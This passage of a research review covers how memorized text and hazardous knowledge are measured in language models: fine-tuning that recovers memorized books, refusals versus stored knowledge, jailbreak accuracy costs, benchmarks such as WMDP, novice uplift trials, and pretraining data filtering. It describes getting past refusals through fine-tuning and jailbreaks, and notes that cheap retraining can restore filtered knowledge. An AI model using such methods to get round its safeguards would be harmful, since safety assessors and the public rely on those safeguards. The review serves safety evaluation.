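Researchers can also draw out memorized text by fine-tuning the model. Cooper describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT made it output parts of New York Times articles it had memorized in its original training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper whose coverage measure Cooper criticizes, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to write full passages from plot summaries. They then tested the models on 81 books by 47 authors. For 51 of these books, all by other writers, the models had been fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels. If a model then recites hundreds of consecutive words from one of those 51 books, it must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

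Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output covered an average of 7.36 per cent of each book, and its longest verbatim run in any book was 26 words. After training on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5 per cent on other authors' books, and coverage of a few books reached 85 to 90 per cent. But this coverage score accepts five-word matches, so it is far more lenient than the score Ahmed and colleagues used. The table gives GPT-4o's figures before and after fine-tuning on Murakami, and shows how differently coverage and the longest single run can behave.

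| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before (words) | Longest run after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 | 394 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 | 425 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 10.8% | 69.2% | 17 | 444 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 12 | 17 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 | 15 |

Coverage rose at least fourfold for every book in the table. For the first three, the longest run grew from a phrase or a sentence to more than a page, which only memorization can reasonably explain. For *The Love Hypothesis*, coverage rose eightfold but the longest run grew by only five words. The model may have memorized parts of that novel, or it may just have become better at writing sentences like those in it.

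To test whether the choice of fine-tuning text mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Virginia Woolf's novels and with machine-generated stories, using *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, while the machine-generated stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text the model already knows from pretraining reactivates its memory of other books. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it used only one test book and Woolf's prose also differs from the machine-generated stories in style. It does show that learning to expand summaries is not enough by itself to bring out long passages.

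### How much of the recovered text was memorized

Cooper objects mainly that five-word matches are too short and that the plot summaries may give away some of the text. Cooper also criticizes the lack of a matched comparison, which would show how much these problems inflate the scores. The paper by Liu and colleagues now includes two controls for chance matches, although neither runs the full procedure on books the models have never seen. Average coverage was 0.9 per cent between pairs of unrelated books, and 11.1 per cent between a book and what the fine-tuned models wrote for unrelated books. GPT-4o's score before fine-tuning was 7.36 per cent, which is below the second figure and so isn't evidence that the model was reciting anything.

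The average of 48.5 per cent after fine-tuning is far above both controls. But the controls don't show how much the summaries helped, because neither involved a summary of the book being scored. The true level of chance matches is probably higher than 11.1 per cent, and nobody has measured how much higher.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that shared more words with the original passage led to longer verbatim matches, and found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that the long matches did not come from the summaries. It is weaker evidence that the summaries did not contribute to the coverage figures, because the check used only the longest match for each passage.

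Their breakdown by length is more useful. In the experiments on other authors' books, 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more, so those longer runs make up a little under 3 per cent of the text on average. The share was much higher for some books. In GPT-4o's output, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In Gemini's, they covered 41.6 per cent of *Sapiens*.

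Of GPT-4o's verbatim runs of more than 20 words, 39.9 per cent came from a different passage of the book from the one summarised. A summary of one scene is very unlikely to supply the exact wording of another.

There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning uncovers hidden memorization, but not that these models can reproduce 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the study of the four commercial models, thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in leading models.

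### The same model before and after instruction tuning

Outsiders can't test GPT-4o as it was before OpenAI turned it into an assistant, but Meta has published both the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version made from it. Liu and colleagues tested both on the same books. The base model's coverage reached 92.0 per cent, with runs of up to 2,680 words. The instruction-tuned model's coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, and rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned it on Murakami. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

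Much of the books' text remained in the model's weights after instruction tuning, even though the scores were low. Further training on Murakami's novels recovered long passages from other people's books, which his novels could not have taught the model. Coverage did not return to the base model's highest level, either because instruction tuning had damaged some of the memorized text or because the further training failed to bring all of it out. Similarly, when a developer claims to have unlearned a text, a low score straight after the change may not last through further training.

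### What a refusal says about hazardous knowledge

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to decline every question about the baker's overnight loaf. Its weights may still store the fact that the recipe uses 350 grams of water. Likewise, an assistant that declines questions about dangerous biology or chemistry may still have the answers in its weights. A safety assessor who only counts refusals is measuring the safeguard. To find out what the model knows, the assessor needs a version without safety training or some other way to get it to answer.

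How much this matters depends on who controls the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its refusals offer little protection against a capable user. If a company runs the model on its own servers, refusals and filters can limit what users get, as they did when GPT-4.1 stopped after one chapter. Courts may also give such safeguards some weight. But safeguards don't change what the model has stored, so they protect people only while they work.

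The book experiments also don't prove that a model has memorized the information it refuses to give. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorized heavily, and these are among the most copied texts on the internet. A model may never have memorized a technical detail from one obscure paper, and it might refuse to discuss that detail in the same words whether or not it had.

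Getting past the refusal doesn't fully show what the model knows, because technical answers are harder to check than passages from novels. If a model produces 6,000 words of Harry Potter, anyone with a copy can check them, and a match that long shows that the model memorized the text. If the assistant is made to answer and wrongly gives 450 grams of water for the loaf, only someone who has the recipe or knows a lot about bread will notice. Few people have the expertise to judge an answer about a weapon, and trying it out would be dangerous and usually illegal.

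In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. These answers were often less accurate than the models' normal answers, with losses ranging from almost none to nearly all of their accuracy. A wrong answer may therefore result from the jailbreak rather than a gap in the model's knowledge, and a confident answer may be invented.

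Fine-tuning can also make it hard for safety assessors to tell what a model already knew. Liu and colleagues could be sure that Murakami's novels, which they used for fine-tuning, did not contain the text of *Coraline*. But if an assessor fine-tunes a model on chemistry papers and it then answers a chemistry question correctly, the papers may have taught it the fact or given it enough to work the fact out. It is safer to fine-tune on unrelated material, as Liu and colleagues did, and to ask questions whose answers the assessor already knows.

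## How hazardous knowledge is measured

Assessors can measure what a model could contribute to a weapon by giving it an exam, having experts grade its advice, or testing whether people do better work with its help. An exam is quick and easy to repeat, but it is very different from anything a criminal would do. A trial with people in a laboratory is much more realistic, but it takes months and can still be inconclusive.

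### Multiple-choice questions

A common test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover cybersecurity (1,987), biology (1,273) and chemistry (408). The model picks one of four options for each question, so a model that picks at random gets about 25 per cent right.

WMDP is a proxy benchmark, which means it replaces dangerous questions with safer, related ones. A public exam on dangerous details would need an answer key, and anyone who read the key would learn those details. WMDP instead tests knowledge that someone with dangerous expertise would probably also have. Similarly, a tester could check for knowledge of a secret bread recipe by asking what yeast does and why dough needs salt. A model that fails these questions probably couldn't explain the recipe, but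 one that passes may never have seen it. A low score is therefore better evidence of ignorance than a high score is of dangerous expertise, unless safety training has simply taught the model to avoid the topic.

Guessing makes intermediate scores harder to interpret. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports that Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B scored 58 per cent on the cyber questions. By this formula, it answered 44 per cent of them correctly without guessing. The true figure could be lower, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will get half of such questions right by guessing.

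Some of the questions don't test even a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In a sample of 128 cyber questions, Easley and Farquhar judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, much of it basic computing. They calculate that a model with no dangerous knowledge, guessing on the other 108, would score about 30 per cent if it got 58 per cent of the harmless questions right and about 37 per cent if it got all of them right. A developer who pushes a model's score down to 25 per cent may therefore have removed ordinary computing knowledge too. The check relied on human judgement and did not cover the biology or chemistry questions.

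### Whether the questions match the documents

WMDP comes with collections of biology and cybersecurity documents that researchers use in unlearning experiments. If the documents contained the answers to WMDP's questions, a tester could measure how much of their text a model recites and use the questions to measure how much of their content it knows. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) examined whether the questions depend on the documents.

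Hu and colleagues took the correct answer to each question, kept the words of at least seven characters, and searched the documents for any of them. They found a match for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cyber questions. A match shows only that a document contains the same word, which it may use in an unrelated context. When they read five of the cyber matches, they found one document that would help a model answer the question and four coincidences.

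Hu and colleagues estimate from five examples, only one of which was a genuine match, that the documents teach the answers to roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the cyber questions. That range is too precise for so small a sample. One genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 70 per cent, so the documents could account for almost none of the cyber questions or for about a third of them. The true share could also be higher than the 46.1 per cent they treat as an upper limit, because their search ignored short words and synonyms, and a document can teach an answer without sharing a long word with it. They did not read any of the biology matches, so the figure of 92.9 per cent may mostly reflect the vocabulary that biology texts share.

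They are more convincing in their broader conclusion that the cyber questions measure a model's ability in the field rather than its memory of these particular documents. One of the five questions they read requires the model to work out a result it could not look up in any document. WMDP can still show whether a model has retained ability in a hazardous field. But a model could recite every document in the collection and answer few of the cyber questions, or answer most of them without having seen the documents. This mismatch also affects how to interpret WMDP scores after filtering or unlearning.

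### Fill-in questions

A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. A fill-in test instead gives the model a sentence with a missing word or phrase. The tester compares the model's answer with the original text, or looks up the probability the model assigns to the original. For example, Hu and colleagues use the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark, which has 3,270 fill-in items about 200 famous people and 2,880 ordinary questions about the same people. The subject is harmless, but the format would work equally well for technical facts.

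A fill-in-the-blank test is the knowledge test closest to an extraction test. If the sentence comes word for word from a training document, the model may fill the blank by reciting. Rewriting the sentence makes that less likely, but the wording can still determine the result. Jang and colleagues' small model could complete nearly every sentence that stated a country's capital, but it failed every time the same fact appeared as a list entry. A fill-in-the-blank test can therefore miss knowledge that a differently worded question would reveal. It can also mark a correct synonym as wrong.

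### Troubleshooting questions written by experts

Someone who attempts a difficult experiment usually needs more than facts, because experiments go wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, contains questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question describes a problem and lists several statements about it, and the model has to pick out every true one. In the version that Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, these questions had four to ten statements. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. Lucky guesses therefore matter much less than on WMDP, although a model that gets nine statements out of ten right gets no credit for that question.

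In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a post from the evaluation group METR (2026). But a model can beat nearly all the experts and still get most of the questions wrong, because the questions are hard. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison averaged about 22 per cent, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resources except language models and colleagues.

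Troubleshooting and factual knowledge are different enough that some assessors test them separately. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) evaluated 18 models. One set of tests covered finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and another covered knowledge of hazardous facts and whether the models refuse to supply them.

Expert-written questions leave out some of the hardest parts of troubleshooting, because the expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them in technical language. A novice might not realize that anything is wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that earlier benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory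 work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer to real troubleshooting, but someone still has to run the experiment and give the data to the model.

### Long answers

In a long-form test, the model writes a plan or an explanation, and graders score it against a list of criteria, such as whether the steps are correct and detailed enough to follow. Of the tests that involve only the model, this type comes closest to what a person planning an attack would want. It is also the hardest to grade, partly because two good answers may be worded very differently.

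In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared long answers with other measures on 12 commercial models, using chemistry and biology questions. They estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice questions, giving more weight to difficult ones. They also measured how well each model resisted repeated attempts to get dangerous content out of it, and how usable that content was when the model complied. The correlations between these three scores ranged from 0.326 to 0.557, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

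Those figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 models. By a standard calculation, even the strongest correlation has a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 0.86, so the three abilities could be almost unrelated or closely linked. Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well they resisted, and the models that resisted best gave answers that were no less usable once they complied. An assessor who measured only knowledge or only refusals would have missed this.

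Jin and colleagues used a language model to grade answers and checked its scores against those of three human experts. The experts agreed closely about how usable the answers were. The model ranked the answers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.63, but its scores averaged 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers therefore use it only to rank models. Treating its scores as a measure of absolute danger would overstate the risk.

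Filters outside the model complicate the results further. Jin and colleagues found that filters on some products silently blocked a large share of requests, up to 78.6 per cent. An assessor who counted blocked requests as harmless answers would be measuring the filter, much as an extraction test on a commercial assistant often measures its refusals.

### Novices working at a computer

None of these tests shows whether a model helps anyone. To measure uplift, researchers give similar people the same tasks with and without the model and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues did this with eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked on the written questions, alternating between language models and the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with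 or without models. People had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models were from 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent when people had models, an increase of roughly three and a half times. They report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent. The table shows average scores out of 1 on four of the tasks, including scores for experts who used only the internet where the study reports them.

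| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| A biology programming task | 0.167 | 0.778 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – |

Novices with models did far better than those without on the first three tasks, and they also beat the experts on both tests with expert scores. On Long-Form Virology, a demanding design task, the models made no clear difference. The researchers attribute this to everyone having received the main scientific paper behind the task, so people without models already had the most useful source and only had to interpret it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others. If their explanation is right, uplift depends on what people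 already have as well as on what the model knows, and the same model could greatly help someone who can't find the right paper without helping someone who already has it.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while novices with models averaged 0.253. Some participants may have failed to get good answers from the models or rejected correct ones. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate how much it helps a beginner. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of general questions, novices with models beat the best model alone. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so this result is weak evidence that people improve on what models can do.

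All this work took place on a screen, so it did not test whether participants could carry out the answers they got. Almost 90 per cent of those with models gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

### Novices working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people do physical laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with language models blocked. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions on how to reach the goals. They had to find out how to do each task and choose the right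 materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the RNA in a sample. The main outcome was completing the middle three, which model much of the laboratory work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Access to models could therefore have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

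The trial was inconclusive because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. They calculate that, with the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting doubled odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

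Other results point to a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, although chance could explain the difference. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance and added it because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

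Hong and colleagues conclude that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, which many of the participants apparently could not do. The trial may have underestimated what more skilled users could achieve, because participants had only four hours of training in using models and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to one. But the people who used models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

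### What has changed since 2025

Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which reanalyzed the laboratory trial using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at one step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill: choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them.

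The original analysis counted 56 of the people with models as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. However, many had also requested wrong pieces. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and the 12 who succeeded were 41 per cent of that group, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to incorrect advice from the models.

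The 41 per cent figure weakens the argument that the trial's results were mainly due to a lack of hands-on skill. It doesn't prove that better advice would have helped everyone equally, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The reanalysis of this step covered only the people with models, so it can't show whether people without them made fewer mistakes.

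Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, but only another trial can measure whether better advice helps more people succeed in a laboratory.

Even a precise estimate of uplift would not measure how likely an attack is, because that also depends on motive, money and materials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

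### Tacit knowledge, checking and planning

Much of what separates a good laboratory worker from a beginner is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. According to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, it includes the muscle memory and sense memory behind delicate procedures, which people usually learn from a mentor. One example is knowing by touch when to stop kneading dough.

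How much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse is in dispute. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of this barrier. The laboratory trial supports them to some extent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique looks. More than half of the people with only the internet also succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to pick up without a mentor than specialists had assumed.

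Checking for errors is a separate skill. Suppose a user making the baker's bread adds 100 grams of salt instead of 10 and asks why the dough isn't rising. A model that can recite the recipe has the correct quantity, but it helps only if it asks what went into the bowl, notices the mistake and explains that the dough would now need ten times as much of everything else. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this kind of help matters. In an automated review of the participants' answers, the share showing major error correction was 37 percentage points higher among people with models, with an interval of about 6 to 67 points. However, only 12 per cent of the participants rated finding errors as the models' most useful contribution.

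People also have to check the model's answers. In the same study, 83 per cent of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, but when they were completely confident in an answer, they scored only about 45 per cent on average. A model that is usually right can therefore still seriously mislead a novice who can't tell which answers are wrong.

Planning is a separate ability, because a model can have the relevant knowledge and still make a poor decision. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an AI agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must choose the next step. The researchers score its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The best two agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude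 Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria.

The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When given one-sentence hints, they often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. Both results are consistent with the agents knowing more than they could use in planning. The scoring may exaggerate this gap, because an agent could choose a sensible experiment that the laboratory didn't. Reilly and colleagues also ran each agent only once per task. The laboratory's records are unlikely to be on the open internet, so reciting training text would not have helped much.

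A text match shows whether a model can reproduce a protocol, but not whether it can spot a mistake in a user's version or decide what to do when the protocol fails.

### Extraction and hazard scores on the same models

The most direct way to find out whether extraction tests measure hazardous knowledge would be to give the same models an extraction test and a hazardous-knowledge test covering the same content. None of the studies discussed so far did this. The closest were CopyBench, which tested the same models for recitation and factual recall but used novels, and the *Memory Decoder* experiments, which compared recitation of biology training answers with performance on a biology benchmark. Neither the biology text nor the benchmark was chosen to represent hazardous knowledge.

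The hazard studies did not measure extraction. WMDP has both documents and questions, but Hu and colleagues only searched the documents for matching words and did not test whether a model could recite them. Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge in 12 models and explicitly left out memorization. They also found that three hazard measures agreed only weakly or moderately, so an extraction score might agree with one of them and not the others. For now, anyone who treats an extraction score as a sign of hazardous knowledge has to rely on evidence from novels, invented facts and ordinary science.

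## What happens when hazardous documents are left out of training

Researchers can also use data filtering to test how training text affects hazardous knowledge. They train two models in the same way, except that they remove documents on a hazardous subject from one model's training data, and then give both models the same exam. If the filtered model does worse, the missing documents are the most likely cause. Researchers can't learn this by comparing commercial models, because those differ in size, training method and many other ways.

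The comparison is relevant to memorization because a model can't memorize text it has never processed. If a developer removes every copy of the baker's book from the training data and the model can still explain how to make an overnight loaf, it must have learned this from other recipes or worked it out. This reasoning holds only if the filter also removes near-copies. Liu and colleagues' retrained models had relearned many deleted passages from near-copies.

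### A model trained without the biology papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion from web pages and then 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. The researchers wanted the models trained on filtered data to lack the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the proxy benchmark.

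The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model compiled from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology collection. In the second, a small classifier identifies which of the flagged documents concern the target subject. The word list is crude and includes even "bioinformatics". In one check, it caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

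The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes every document the word list flags. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the first phase of training (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36 per cent in the second. The "weak" filter works the same way in the first phase, but in the second it deletes a flagged document only if the classifier flags it too, so it removed 4.96 per cent there. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

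### What the filtered models could still answer

WMDP-Bio questions have four options, but always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The remaining 868 form a shortcut-resistant subset. The researchers also made a fill-in version of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options side by side. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers given the question, and counts the most probable as the model's choice.

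| Test | No filter (%) | Strong filter (%) | Weak filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, shortcut-resistant | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, fill-in version | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Random guessing scores 25 per cent on each version of WMDP-Bio. Both filtered models scored about the same as that on the fill-in version. On the shortcut-resistant questions, they scored nine or ten points above chance, about half the unfiltered model's margin.

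Much of that remaining margin may still come from guessing. Three models saw only the answer options, and the best of them got 54.67 per cent of the full benchmark right. Without the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, its score falls to about 34 per cent on the remaining questions, which were meant to resist guessing. The filtered models scored about the same on those questions, even though they could read them. But the options-only model was ten times their size and probably better at guessing, so the filtered models may have kept some relevant knowledge from ordinary biology texts.

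Another reason to distrust small changes in these scores comes from an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information. They hoped that training on the false papers would mislead the filtered models, but it often raised the models' scores. False papers are unlikely to teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

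A general loss of ability does not seem to explain the lower scores. The average on four tests of general knowledge and language barely changed under the strong filter and rose slightly under the weak one. Lack of practice with exams does not seem to explain the lower scores either. After extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects, the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one each improved by about two points on the shortcut-resistant questions, so the gap between them remained.

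Earlier researchers argued that a model might reconstruct hazardous knowledge from harmless material, such as high-school chemistry. These models showed little sign of doing so, but they were weak even for their size. The best of them scored 52.8 per cent on the full benchmark, compared with 72.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A model that reasons much better might work out more of what the filter removed.

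### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A low score can also mean that a model has knowledge that appears only after further training, as with the memorized books. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training their filtered models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous subject. The biology scores did not rise. The same training quickly restored the scores of models whose hazardous knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, although a different method of drawing it out might have found more.

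The researchers also trained the filtered models on the removed subject, using WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers, which includes the papers experts used to write the benchmark questions. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

That much computing is still a small obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues think the documents could be harder to obtain than the computing, since producing WMDP's questions and collections cost more than $200,000. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort a truly dangerous collection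 would take to produce, or how well training on it would work.

### When the prompt supplies the information

Filtering limits what a model stores in its weights, but the model can still use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all performed well when the prompt included the abstract.

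A model trained without any text about bread would behave similarly. It couldn't give the amount of water for an overnight loaf, but if a user pasted in the baker's recipe, it could find the 350 grams and probably adjust the amount for more flour. An extraction test would correctly show that the model had memorized nothing of the recipe, but it wouldn't measure the model's ability to help a user who supplies it.

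The abstract test shows that the models could find the answer in a passage, which is much easier than planning an experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that human experts search the web for technical answers more effectively than non-experts do, and that the same may be true of models. The researchers knew of no direct test of whether a large model with a search tool but no knowledge of a subject can match a model with that knowledge on complex tasks.

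It is also unclear how much such a model would help its user. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with access to the search tool could read the same documents without the model. In a virology design task, models made no clear difference to novices who already had the main paper. But a novice who can't understand the paper might benefit from a model that explains it.

### Removing passages instead of whole documents

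Filters that remove whole documents delete a lot of harmless text, and they miss technical remarks in documents about other subjects. A model can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a few words of it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not based on the words on both sides, so "virus" could count as medical in one article but not in another about computers. In the stricter version of the method, a placeholder replaced every token labelled medical, and the model was never trained to predict the original.

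The researchers measured the effect by how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's computing power with token filtering, and about one thirtieth with document filtering. This comparison makes token filtering look more effective than it is, because token filtering directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words, which is what the measure tests.

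Exam results are a fairer guide. On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering left the largest models close to random guessing, and token filtering produced the lower score on one of them. Neither kind noticeably affected scores in other sciences or the humanities, although token filtering slightly lowered them in biology, the subject closest to medicine. When the models had to write their own answers to common health questions, one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made correct answers to these questions at least ten times rarer; the paper gives both tenfold and twentyfold reductions.

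That answer uses medical words but shows no medical knowledge. The filtered models could also distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered ones. A tester who looked only for medical words in a model's output would therefore overestimate its medical knowledge.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a slight increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. The models evidently learned a lot from the medical text that slipped through. This fits the earlier finding that a model can learn a fact from many scattered documents without memorizing any of them.

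### Protein models trained without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that process proteins instead of language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. These models learn by predicting hidden letters, and researchers can use the predictions to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so researchers can define what to remove much more easily than they can with web pages.

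The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close non-viral relatives, together about 4.8 per cent of the database. A slightly narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted mutation effects and laboratory measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231. Larger models therefore lose more when relevant data is missing, which agrees with what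 Rathi and Radford found for medical text.

The models did worse mostly on the virus families that the researchers had removed. At 650 million parameters, a model trained without some families showed little general decline on the rest. The ability to predict a family's proteins thus depended mainly on data from that family rather than from other viruses.

Training on other data can restore part of the performance lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues gave the largest filtered model extra training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and measurements of viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Training on the removed viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most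 about $80 of computing.

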